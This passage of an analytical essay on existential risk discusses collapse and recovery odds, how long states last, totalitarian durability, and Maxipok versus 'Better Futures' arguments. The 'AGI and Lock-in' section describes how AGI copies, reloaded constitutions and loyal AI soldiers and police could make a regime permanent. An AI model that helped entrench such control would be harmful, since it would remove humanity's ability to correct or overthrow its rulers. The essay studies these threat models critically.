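If $s$ is 50% and $r$ is 90%, humanity eventually succeeds 91% of the time. If $s is only 10%, the figure drops to 53%. If each round also uses up coal and ore, so that the chance of recovery falls from 90% the first time to 70%, 50%, 30%, 10% and then zero, the figure drops to 26%. These inputs are made up, but they illustrate how someone could agree with Rodriguez that the next collapse would probably be temporary and still expect humanity to end in permanent poverty.

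There is a little evidence that recoveries get harder. Andrew Curry, in Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), recounts research on the Pueblo societies of the south-western United States, where population, maize and urban life declined in crises around the years 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and recovery was slower each time. But these crises were regional and people could move elsewhere, so the pattern is at best an analogy for the whole world.

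Even human extinction might not permanently end civilisation in our part of the cosmos, MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). If humans died out and most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. He also puts the chance that aliens would one day settle the region at around 50%. If we treat these as independent 50% chances, there is a 25% chance that the region stays empty. If the replacements would be as good as we are, preventing human extinction is then worth about 75% less than it would be if extinction were certain to leave the region empty. Read literally, Bostrom's definition of humanity as intelligent life that began on Earth would even include an intelligent species descended from today's rodents.

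### How long states have lasted

A dystopia usually needs a state to maintain it, so the obvious way to estimate its $h$ is from the record of past states. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes a dataset of start and end dates for more than 440 states between 3100 BCE and 2021. Kemp defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that coercively extract resources from a territory's population and impose rules on it. Where experts disagree about a date, the dataset records the lowest and highest credible estimates.

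In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and colleagues, including Kemp, analysed the premodern part of this collection, a sample of 324 states. They compared the results with those for 291 polities in Seshat, another historical database. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) says the sample spans five millennia, while Resilience dates it from 2000 BC to AD 1800.

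Survival analysis, a method that actuaries and doctors apply to deaths, can also be applied to states. It measures, for each age, what share of the states that lasted that long ended soon afterwards. In humans, the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years. One analysis of states found that the risk of ending rose steeply over the first two centuries and then stayed roughly level. An earlier study of 42 empires, which Kemp summarises, found a constant risk, so that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. The newer analysis has a far larger sample, which is a reason to prefer it.

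The average lifespan of past states may be a poor guide to how long a worldwide tyranny could last. States in this research lasted about 200 years on average. If the risk were constant, that average would mean an $h$ of about 39% per century. A tyranny's chance of lasting 10,000 years would then be about 2 in 10<sup>22</sup>, which would practically rule out permanent dystopia. But the same constant rate would give a state only one chance in 22,000 of lasting 2,000 years, and Scheffer and colleagues write that some persisted for millennia because the risk levelled off. If so, the long-lived states must have faced a much lower risk than the average.

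The data also measure the wrong thing for this purpose, because a dystopia could survive many of the changes they count as an "end". Kemp explains that an end can be a full collapse of political and economic institutions, a change of political form, such as Rome's move from republic to empire, or simply a new ruling family. An older study he cites counts 22 Chinese dynasties between 221 BCE and 1912, but emperors ruled throughout most of that time, and a peasant who paid taxes to one dynasty and then to the next might have noticed little difference. Kemp hopes to separate real collapses from the replacement of elites in a later version of the dataset, which would make it much more useful here.

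The end of a state has sometimes left most people better off. Resilience reports a calculation that the late western Roman Empire had reached about three quarters of the theoretical maximum for wealth inequality. A high $h$ would therefore be a reason for hope for people living in a dystopia.

The most serious gap is that practically every state in the sample had neighbours, and a world state would have none. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulated agrarian states in the Old World. In the simulation, 30% of the states fell to internal crisis and growing neighbours annexed the rest. A state without rivals would avoid annexation, but all of the largest simulated empires fell to internal crisis. Their populations grew until there were more members of the elite than positions for them, and the surplus members broke the state apart.

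That result is a reason to doubt that size brings safety, but it isn't conclusive, because the model assumes the internal mechanism. Other research casts doubt on any universal curve. *Cliophysics*, a study of how long political regimes last, finds that in some countries the risk of political change is high at first, then low, then high again, while other countries follow different patterns. Scheffer, quoted by the University of Exeter, argues that modern societies can't expect to be immune to the forces that brought down older states, such as perceived unfairness and scarcity. He's probably right about the states that exist now, but the writers who take permanent dystopia seriously have in mind a regime that uses new technology to remove those forces.

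### Caplan on the weak points of tyranny

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why the totalitarian states of the twentieth century were so short-lived. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became much less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were less willing to use the same methods. Caplan therefore saw succession as the main weakness of these regimes, since a founder can't make his successors share his beliefs.

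The second weakness of a totalitarian regime is that other countries exist. Rivals can defeat it in war, and rulers and subjects who can see a richer and freer society next door find it harder to keep believing in their own system. A totalitarian world government would face neither problem.

Technology could reduce the remaining risk to a totalitarian regime. Better surveillance would catch dissidents before they could organise, and might expose a disloyal candidate for the leadership before he took over. Longer lives for leaders would delay the succession. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. He lowered the figure to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if the number fell to one. He was clearly more worried about political unification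 than about technology.

However, a thousand years is short by the standard of the table above. A regime with an $h$ of 1% would very probably last that long but would have almost no chance of lasting a million years. Caplan's 5% is best understood as an estimate of the probability of a very long dark age, and only some unknown part of it is the probability of an existential catastrophe.

North Korea is an awkward case for his theory. Power there has passed from father to son to grandson, beside a rich democracy, so bad successions and visible rivals are not always enough to bring a regime down. But surveillance, long-lived leaders and loyalty tests might not make a regime permanent either. Surveillance needs people to operate it, and they are well placed to plot. A leader who lives for ten thousand years could change his mind, and a candidate who passes every loyalty test at forty may think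 differently at sixty, once he is in charge.

### What artificial general intelligence would change

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could provide a way around these human weaknesses. AGI is AI that can do practically all the mental work people can. They claim that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. They do not claim that anyone will set up such an institution, or that its goals would be bad.

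Under one definition, a feature of the future is locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards. MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows. In the Forethought essay, he explains that the everyday sense of "lock-in" is misleading because it suggests that change is impossible. Rulers can lock in the future just as effectively if they could change course at any time but reliably choose not to. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily have failed to occur and that then last for much of civilisation's remaining life.

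The proposal has four parts, each of which removes one cause of ending. As long as the separate risks are small, they roughly add up:

$$h \approx h_{\text{drift}} + h_{\text{technical}} + h_{\text{internal}} + h_{\text{outside}}$$

For an even chance of lasting a million years, the combined risk from the four threats must be no more than 0.007% per century. Even if three of them were eliminated, the fourth would have to stay within that limit.

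**Preserved goals.** Judges interpret a written constitution, and each generation of judges brings new values. An AGI could be both the text and its interpreter. In MacAskill's summary for Forethought, a dominant power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, then stores copies of that AGI. Later AGIs will learn and change, so the institution periodically reloads the original to check that they still follow the founding goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

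Values could still drift. The original has no information about the world after its creation, so later systems have to describe each new situation to it, and a slanted description might bias its answer in their favor. The founding goals may also leave some questions unanswered. If the constitution protects "persons" and someone invents a new kind of mind, the original must decide whether the word applies, and a long series of reasonable extensions could end up far from what the founders meant. The scheme also assumes that the founders can give an AGI the goals they intend. If they fail, the outcome could still be permanent, because an AGI could preserve the wrong goals in the same way.

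**Error correction.** Digital information can last indefinitely, because machines can compare copies and repair the damaged ones. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies in different places, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and replaces the failures every year. If failures are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is

$$0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$$

Over a million years this comes to about 1 in 10<sup>14</sup>, which is negligible. But, as with isolated groups of survivors, a single cause could ruin every copy at once. Suppose there is one chance in 100,000 per year of such an event, for example a fault in the shared software or sabotage by whoever manages the repairs. The chance of lasting a million years then falls to 0.005%. Extra copies offer hardly any protection against a common cause, so the technical argument is only as strong as the case that every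 common cause has been removed.

Every past tyrant has needed soldiers and police who might refuse an order or stage a coup, but AGI soldiers and police could have obedience to the constitution as their own goal. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who trains a close imitation of himself and makes every member of the Politburo, the police and the army a copy. This would remove the infighting over careers that destroyed the largest empires in the simulation, because the copies would share the founder's goals.

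Internal conflict is most likely at the beginning, before the machines are in charge. Several people have to agree on the constitution, and each has a reason to seize control of the project while that is still possible. Even exact copies of one selfish man might come into conflict, since each would want power for himself rather than for the other copies. A constitution that serves an impersonal goal avoids this conflict, but a real founding coalition would probably want some personal privileges as well.

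**No outside competitor.** Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose that most of the world's economic and military power backs the institution, so no rival can overthrow it. MacAskill thinks a single ruler isn't strictly necessary. Two countries could bind themselves by a treaty if each could verify that all the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty. Or military technology might favour defenders so heavily that whoever held a territory at the start would keep it.

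Castles and trenches gave defenders such an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill replies that inventions must eventually run out, after which no new weapon could upset the balance. But a regime could never be sure it had reached that point, and until it did, every discovery would be a risk. Natural disasters seem manageable for a civilisation that advanced, but aliens might not be. If MacAskill is right that there is roughly an even chance of aliens arriving to settle an empty region, a locked-in civilisation would have a substantial chance of eventually having neighbours. Its survival would then depend on whether defence really is easier than attack between the stars.

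These objections make it hard to say with confidence that the total is below 0.007% per century. They don't refute *AGI and Lock-in*, because the institution could in principle reduce every risk they identify, and it would have superintelligent help. The paper's argument does show that one can't dismiss a very low $h$ by pointing to history, because the main historical causes of change (death, disloyalty and foreign rivals) might all disappear together.

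### From ten years in power to a million

A government could make its rule permanent in stages. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill describes a world government that can probably hold power for 10 years. It uses that time to secure its rule for another 20, then uses those years to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come well before the technology for permanent rule exists.

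Seventeen such periods are enough to pass a million years. If each has a 95% chance of success, the chance of getting that far is $0.95^{17}$, or 42%, and the chance of reaching a billion years is 25%. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of reaching a million years drops to 2%. So the idea works only if rulers are very good at turning one period of security into a longer one. The premodern record is evidence against this, because the risk to states rose over their first two centuries. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on new technology reversing that pattern.

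MacAskill describes several ways a dystopia could become permanent. Rulers who don't age have no need for heirs. Most future minds will probably be AIs, whose creators will choose their preferences, and parents may one day be able to do the same for children. He therefore thinks that the subjects of a future dictatorship would more likely endorse it than secretly hate it, so the regime might not need surveillance. In Ord's terms, this would be a desired dystopia rather than an enforced one. People might also alter their own minds. A zealot could make himself unable to doubt his religion, and social pressure could lead more ordinary people to do something similar with their political opinions.

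MacAskill goes further than Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman by arguing that events within our lifetimes are fairly likely to have some form of lasting influence. He cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which at the time put the chance of AGI, on one definition, at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He expects AGI to speed up technological progress so much that even a small lead could make one country or alliance dominant. Its leaders would have respectable reasons to increase surveillance, such as stopping terrorists from building biological weapons, and this surveillance would also keep them in power.

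MacAskill thinks many rulers of a dystopia would try to make it permanent, because people with power have so often tried to entrench their beliefs. But most of the attempts he cites did not last. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. Hitler crushed his rivals within the party in 1934 and was dead eleven years later, and the Khmer Rouge lost power in 1979. The clearest success on his list is the crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 of them. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. The crusade helped destroy a rival belief, but it did not make the crusaders' own order permanent, since Catholic Europe split apart two centuries later.

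History therefore supports MacAskill's claim about motives much better than it supports any claim about success, which again depends on the new technology. His own estimate is fairly moderate. He expects the uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, measured as a variance, to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. This reduction includes lasting changes that are good or middling as well as dystopias.

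## Does every future that avoids catastrophe count as flourishing?

Bostrom and Ord count any future that avoids catastrophe as flourishing, but such futures may have little in common. One could hold a hundred billion contented people on a single planet, and another could hold billions of times as many, all living far better than anyone does today. Grouping them together is harmless if they differ little in value, or if nobody alive now can affect which one happens. Several philosophers now dispute that either condition holds.

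### Existential hope

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines a catastrophe as a large loss of expected value. It calls the opposite, an event that leaves expected value much higher than before, an "existential eucatastrophe", using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. The chance of such an event is "existential hope".

Suppose a world regime has cut the chance of a very good future from 80% to 10%, which is a catastrophe. If people overthrow it and the chance returns to 80%, expected value rises eightfold, which is a eucatastrophe. If they instead lose their last hope of escape, that is a second catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the origin of life as a past example of a eucatastrophe, since it may have greatly improved the planet's prospects.

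The hope of a good outcome is often just the chance of avoiding a bad one. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) uses a simple model to find the exceptions. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the future is worth 1 if humanity manages some great achievement, 0.1 if it survives without it, and 0 if it goes extinct. Leaving extinction aside, how much success or failure changes the future's expected value depends on how likely success was.

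| Chance of the achievement beforehand | Expected value beforehand | If it happens | If it becomes impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.955 | Value rises 5% | Value falls 90% |
| 50% | 0.55 | Value rises 82% | Value falls 82% |
| 2% | 0.118 | Value rises more than eightfold | Value falls 15% |

In the middle row, making the achievement more likely both reduces existential risk and raises existential hope. In the top row, success is nearly the status quo, so only failure is a dramatic event. A list of catastrophes leaves out the bottom row, where failure is roughly what everybody expected and involves no disaster.

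Greaves leaves open whether people could effectively bring about any eucatastrophes of this sort. She also doubts one of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's illustrations, in which people raise existential hope by preparing the world for whatever obstacles come. If the obstacles are further catastrophes, such preparation is just ordinary risk reduction.

### Survival multiplied by value

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues in effect that a truly great future belongs in the bottom row. He treats the expected value of the future as the product of two factors, $S \times F$. "Surviving", $S$, is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. "Flourishing", $F$, is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a loss, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

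Suppose that $S$ is 80% and $F$ is 10%. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add $0.2 \times 0.1$, or 2% of the best feasible value. Leaving the risk alone and making every surviving future as good as possible would add $0.8 \times 0.9$, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. In general,

$$\frac{\text{shortfall in value}}{\text{shortfall from non-survival}} = \frac{S(1-F)}{(1-S)F}$$

This ratio is above one whenever $S$ is larger than $F$. The first three rows below use MacAskill's inputs, and the others show the results for someone with different views.

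| $S$ | $F$ | Gain from perfect survival | Gain from perfect value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98% | 9,801 |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 45% | 9 |
| 80% | 80% | 16% | 16% | 1 |
| 80% | 95% | 19% | 4% | 0.2 |

The inputs are illustrative, although MacAskill says that 80% and 10% are close to his own views. Nobody has measured $F$, and his estimate has changed over time. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that he put it below 1% in *What We Owe the Future*, then close to 10%, and then between 5% and 10% after more analysis. With $S$ held at 80%, those figures give ratios of at least 396, then about 36, then between 36 and 76. Because the ratio can change tenfold when one person revises his estimate, the argument is a good reason to investigate $F$ but a poor basis for setting a budget.

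The ratio also depends on how good the best feasible future is, because $F$ is measured against it. If that future turned out to be ten times better than anyone had supposed, $F$ would fall from 10% to 1% and the ratio would rise to 396, though the futures people were likely to get would be no worse than before. A future worth 10% of the best, or a thousandth of it, could still be wonderful to live in.

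Nobody can remove either shortfall completely. For small changes, one percentage point of $F$ is worth eight times one percentage point of $S$ on the original inputs, and raising $F$ from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating every risk of catastrophe. This comparison doesn't account for how hard it is to raise $F$ by a point. MacAskill regards this as the strongest objection to his view, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable. In favour of working on $F$, he argues that almost everybody already has selfish reasons to fear a catastrophe, while very few people worry about a pleasant future that falls short. He also borrows Philip Trammell's point that a world that only just escapes destruction is probably badly run, so the futures that risk reduction saves may be worse than average.

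It is also unclear whether a mediocre future counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's class of flawed realisation covers civilisations that achieve only a small part of the possible value, and a tenth might well be a small part. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a worthless future, a 75% chance of one worth 4% of the best, and a 5% chance of the best itself. If only the worthless futures are catastrophes, then $S$ is 80% and $F$ is 10%, as before. If the 4% futures are catastrophes too, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 5%, every future that avoids it is as good as possible, and all the work MacAskill calls improving flourishing counts as preventing existential catastrophe. Since the facts are the same in both cases, some of this dispute is about how large a loss has to be to count as "drastic", and Bostrom never fixed a number.

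### A narrow target

To explain why $F$ might be as low as 10%, *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) first defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future with at least 90% of that future's value is "near-best", or a eutopia, and one with at least 50% is "mostly great". The paper measures value by gambles, so a future is worth half as much as the best if getting it for certain would be exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction.

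By that measure, Moorhouse and MacAskill's position is hard to accept at first. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, free to live as they like and at peace on a restored Earth, with minimal suffering among animals or machines. Most people would probably refuse to stake it on a coin toss for the best feasible future. But if it is worth less than half as much as that future, the coin toss is the better prospect. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitive, and they add that a gamble can be the better prospect even if it wouldn't be right for anyone to impose it.

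The argument that avoiding catastrophe is not enough for flourishing rests on how easily one mistake could spoil an otherwise splendid world. If digital minds come to outnumber people and the law treats them as software, their owners may give them far worse lives than they could have had. If the law instead gives them votes, they will soon outvote humans, and that could lose nearly everything worthwhile if value depends on something distinctively human. A civilisation might also fill itself with machines that feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or projects. That would be close to ideal if only conscious experience matters, but close to worthless if friendship, knowledge and projects matter too. Some philosophers also hold that a life adds value only if its total wellbeing exceeds a certain level, in which case a vast population of happy but very brief minds could make the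 world worse. In many of these cases, no cautious middle course is acceptable on every reasonable moral view.

History offers some support. For most of the time since the invention of farming, people lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or savage punishments, and many saw nothing wrong with these practices. The examples show that societies make grave moral errors, but we can't tell from them what fraction of the possible value each error removed, which is the quantity in dispute.

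To show how flaws could add up, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of a future as a product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors,

$$V = x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5, \qquad E[V] = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 0.03$$

A future better than 75% of the others scores only 0.034, whereas one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. Only about one future in 65 scores at least half that. Similarly, somebody with money, friends and a good career who also has severe chronic pain may have a life much closer to average than to excellent.

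However, the low figure comes mostly from multiplying the factors. If value were the average of the five factors, the typical future would score 0.5. The figure also depends on assuming that the factors are independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds properly might also be wise about population and space. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected value would be $1/6$, more than five times the figure above. The model clearly illustrates what a fragile utopia would be like, but the claim that utopia is fragile needs other support.

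A narrow target can still be a likely outcome. Forethought points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are everywhere because people set out to build them. Future people could aim at the best outcome in the same way, and they might not all have to. Suppose most of them would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia, while a minority wants as much happiness as the universe can hold. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority the rest of the roughly 20 billion galaxies that civilisation could affect. Each side would get almost everything it wanted. Forethought considers a bargain of this kind the most likely route to a mostly great future, provided that the parties can trade and don't extract concessions by threatening to create things the others abhor.

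### Maxipok and the world government

Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, does not account for such differences among good futures. Under this rule, people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against Maxipok in detail.

The argument begins with some bookkeeping. Let $x$ be an action and $b$ a baseline in which people waste the time or money they control. Let $C$ stand for an existential catastrophe, and measure the value of the future, $V$, on a scale where catastrophe is worth zero. Then

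- $P_x = P(\neg C \mid x)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe if people do $x$;
- $K_x = E[V \mid \neg C, x]$ is the expected value of the future if they do $x$ and avoid catastrophe;
- $P_b$ and $K_b$ are the same quantities for the baseline.

Since catastrophe contributes nothing, the expected value of doing $x$ is $P_xK_x$. The gain over the baseline is

$$\Delta EV_x = P_xK_x - P_bK_b = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

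The first term is the action's "existential impact", the part that comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is its "trajectory impact", the part that comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. Maxipok focuses entirely on the first.

Because the formula sets every catastrophe at zero, it would assign no value to replacing a permanent hell with a painless extinction, although this might be the most important thing anybody ever did. Typologies that group worthless futures with terrible ones have the same problem.

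Forethought applies the distinction to an imagined choice. Small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone, and governments are considering whether to form a strong world government. It would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. So $P_b = 0.99$, $P_x = 1$ and $K_x = 0.95K_b$, and

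$$\Delta EV_x = (1 - 0.99)K_b + 1 \times (0.95K_b - K_b) = 0.01K_b - 0.05K_b = -0.04K_b$$

The government loses 4% of the value that the future would otherwise have had, and Maxipok recommends it anyway.

The example's conclusion depends on its numbers. If the initial extinction risk were 10%, the same government would be worth having, with a net gain of 5%. The conclusion also depends on the 5% loss being permanent. If the authoritarian controls have only a 15% chance of lasting, and otherwise fade within a few thousand years, the expected loss is about 0.75% and the government is worth having. The break-even point is a 20% chance of lasting. Bostrom has taken the underlying trade-off seriously in his work on dangerous technology and global governance. The example does show that avoiding catastrophe and improving the future can conflict, and that Maxipok gives no weight to the second.

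### Three arguments for an empty middle

A single counterexample doesn't refute a rule of thumb, so Forethought asks what would have to be true for Maxipok to be reliable. It restates the rule as a claim that, in decisions with the highest long-term stakes, any action that comes close to the greatest possible overall impact must come almost as close to the greatest possible existential impact. For instance, an action that achieves 90% of the first would have to achieve at least 88% of the second.

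Every future that avoids catastrophe would count as flourishing if Dichotomy were true. Dichotomy is the claim that possible futures form two clusters, one with near-zero value and one with very high value, that futures between them are unlikely, and that nothing people do can move the future outside the clusters. Given two modest assumptions, that people can change how likely the bad cluster is and that differences within a cluster are small, the only way to do much good is to make the bad cluster less likely and the good one more likely. Forethought considers three reasons to believe Dichotomy.

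**Good enough societies might converge.** Bostrom once suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would in time approach the optimal path. A society good enough to reach 1% of the possible value would then go on to reach, say, 90%, much as a planet pulls in anything that passes close enough. Wealth might help. Suppose people's preferences have the form

$$U = f(x) + g(y)$$

where $x$ is spending on themselves, with diminishing returns, and $y$ is spending on moral goods, with roughly constant returns. If $f(x) = 1000\ln x$ and $g(y) = y$, a person spends the first 1,000 units selfishly and everything after that on the good. Someone with a billion units would devote 99.9999% of them to it. Very rich descendants with only a faint wish to do good might still give it nearly everything.

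But people can also have selfish wants that never run out. They may want to live for as long as possible or to collect galaxies, and if many people each want to be the richest, there is no limit to what they want in total. Others might spend everything on temples to a favoured god. Forethought estimates that billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth could earn, which is weak evidence against generosity rising with wealth. More reflection doesn't guarantee agreement either, since people whose views are close after a little reflection may be far apart after a lot. An immortal dictator might learn the moral truths, if there are any, and not care, or might avoid learning them to keep his present desires. If there are no moral truths, different people have little reason to arrive at exactly the same ideal.

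These replies make convergence on the best future doubtful, but they don't by themselves show that any future would have intermediate value. A dictator who covers the galaxy in statues of himself may produce a future of almost no value, which would belong in Dichotomy's lower cluster.

**Value might have a ceiling.** Suppose that the value of an outcome $o$ is

$$V(o) = f\left(\sum_i v_i(o)\right)$$

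where $v_i(o)$ is the wellbeing of individual $i$ and $f$ always rises but levels off below some maximum. If the ceiling is low, the common-sense utopia is already close to it, and so are most other futures in which people thrive. Many people's intuitions fit this view, since few would trade that utopia for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better.

The ceiling on value has to be at a convenient height, low enough that most decent futures nearly reach it but high enough that the present world doesn't. Oddly, the good an action does today would also depend on how happy ancient peoples or distant aliens were, because their wellbeing helps determine how near the ceiling the universe already is. If the universe contains a great many aliens, humans can change the total by only a tiny fraction. Over such a small range, value rises in almost a straight line, so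 someone who believes in the ceiling should act almost as if it weren't there. The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this still leaves most futures short of great if goods and bads are counted separately, since a small amount of serious harm would then outweigh goods whose value had already levelled off.

Harm is the hardest case for the view that value levels off with scale. A hell ten times larger seems about ten times as bad, with no apparent limit. If goodness levels off within one solar system and badness doesn't, then a hell spread over the roughly $10^{22}$ star systems within reach would outweigh any utopia by a factor of more than $10^{22}$. On that view, even a one in $10^{22}$ chance of such a hell would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Forethought points out that Maxipok certainly doesn't recommend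 extinction. Someone could avoid this conclusion by limiting badness as well, but they would then have to say that past some point further torture hardly matters.

The best use of resources might be far better than all the others. Forethought uses "valorium" to mean whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. If valorium is more than a thousand times better than the average of the ordinary good uses, a civilisation that doesn't make it is worth very little compared with one that does.

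The comparison has to be with likely uses of matter. Almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, but almost none is a working car either, and General Motors still makes cars. The evidence about likely uses is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky described the moments around his epileptic seizures similarly. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. However, people's perception of light, sound and weight rises only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may work in a similar way, at least within one type of experience.

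Forethought also asks whether you would rather have ten years as good as the best moments of your life so far, or three days of the best experience possible for any mind, followed by almost ten years of feeling neither good nor bad. Three days is about a twelve-hundredth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first option seems to doubt that the best possible experience is more than a thousand times better. But humans did not evolve to be as happy as possible, and people may be unable to imagine what they are turning down. Forethought remains agnostic about whether the best experience is that much better, which seems right.

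Moorhouse and MacAskill's case for a narrow target, the view that great futures are rare, relies partly on a milder version of the same idea, that a few uses of resources are far more efficient than the rest. The more extreme that difference is, the more strongly it supports both their view and the view that futures are either great or negligible. A critic of Maxipok who relies on the narrow target therefore needs a separate reason to expect futures in between.

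### Shared space and uncertain theories

Dividing the universe would provide one. If several groups settle space and keep what they claim, some may use their share superbly while others waste theirs. Let $q$ be the share held by groups that make valorium, and let everyone else's use be a thousandth as good. The value of the future, as a fraction of the best, is

$$q + 0.001(1-q)$$

With $q$ at 30%, this comes to about 30%. It could equally be 5% or 80%, and each extra percentage point of territory adds about one percentage point of value, even if no catastrophe is prevented. Forethought notes that the same happens on a smaller scale when individuals split their money between selfish and moral ends.

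The strength of this argument depends on the number of groups. If there were a million equal groups, each with an independent 30% chance of using its share of space well, the fraction of space used well would almost always be within 0.2 percentage points of 30%. Futures would then cluster at zero if humanity died out before dividing space and near 30% if it didn't. That would make preventing extinction look more important again. But the groups' values would hardly be independent, since they would all descend from the same few cultures and institutions on Earth. Influencing those cultures and institutions could shift the whole average, which is the sort of action that Dichotomy rules out.

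Forethought's other general argument is that nobody knows which of these theories is true. Someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy and some to a smooth spread of futures should therefore assign some probability to futures of middling value. How much depends on the credences, and someone who is 95% confident in Dichotomy will assign very little.

A defender of Dichotomy can answer that the stakes are higher if Dichotomy is true. If valorium exists, the best futures are enormously better than they would otherwise be, so perhaps one should act as though it exists even if it probably doesn't. Forethought replies that this reasoning has no stopping point. To use made-up credences, someone might give 10% to the best use being a thousand times better than the ordinary ones, 1% to its being a hundred thousand times better, and 0.1% to its being ten billion times better. Multiplying each credence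 by its stakes gives 100, 1,000 and ten million. The least likely theory dominates, and a still more extreme one would dominate that. The reply has some force, but it mostly shows that nobody knows how to compare stakes across moral theories, which leaves the critics of Dichotomy without a method too.

Maxipok would also be sound if nothing short of catastrophe had lasting effects. Forethought replies that anyone who doubts such lasting effects should also doubt that dictatorships last. Such a sceptic would maximise the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives, which is a narrower aim than Maxipok, and could even accept an AI takeover. Forethought considers some form of lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction.

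### What a defender of Maxipok can keep

Bostrom anticipated part of this. In a passage Forethought quotes, he explained that thinking in terms of existential risk helps most when likely futures divide "relatively sharply" into excellent and terrible, and less when many comparable possibilities shade into one another. He also offered Maxipok only as a rule of thumb, which should be judged by how well people do by following it compared with the alternatives. Forethought's restatement is much stricter. Replacing the rule would require showing that people who aim at better values, or at a fairer division of space, would usually achieve more than people who aim at avoiding catastrophe. Maxipok has at least one practical advantage, which is that rival governments might agree to avoid catastrophe even if they disagree about almost everything else.

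A weaker form of Dichotomy is easier to believe. The weaker claim is that most lock-ins that move humanity away from the best futures leave less than a tenth of the value otherwise available. Lock-ins that lose this much value would themselves be existential catastrophes, so anyone following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them.

The world government looks different in this light. Forethought supposes that it makes every future 5% worse. Suppose instead that it has a 5% chance of hardening into a permanent tyranny that destroys practically all value, and a 95% chance of doing no lasting harm. The expected value is $0.95K_b$, exactly as before. But now $P_x$ is 0.95 and $K_x$ equals $K_b$, so

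$$\Delta EV_x = (0.95 - 0.99)K_b + 0.95 \times 0 = -0.04K_b$$

The whole loss is now in the first term, so Maxipok correctly rejects the government. A small chance of ruin seems at least as plausible a result of permanent authoritarian control as a uniform 5% discount.

The division of space is harder to redescribe this way. If one civilisation makes superb use of half the accessible galaxies and another wastes the other half, half the possible value is permanently lost. The half that remains is well above the one-tenth line, so the outcome is not a catastrophe, and a three-way sort would classify it as flourishing. A defender of Maxipok could raise the line and call it a catastrophe, but would then have to say the same of a future that achieves 60% or 70% of the possible value.

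MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would be like, and that committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake. For the near term, he proposes aiming instead for "viatopia", a condition from which society can steer itself towards a near-best future. He suggests that viatopia would have very low existential risk, many moral outlooks, many futures still open and thoughtful ways of making major decisions. Someone who accepted the weaker Dichotomy and followed Maxipok would want most of the same things, because keeping futures open is also how one avoids a ruinous lock-in.

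## Whose values decide which futures are dystopian?

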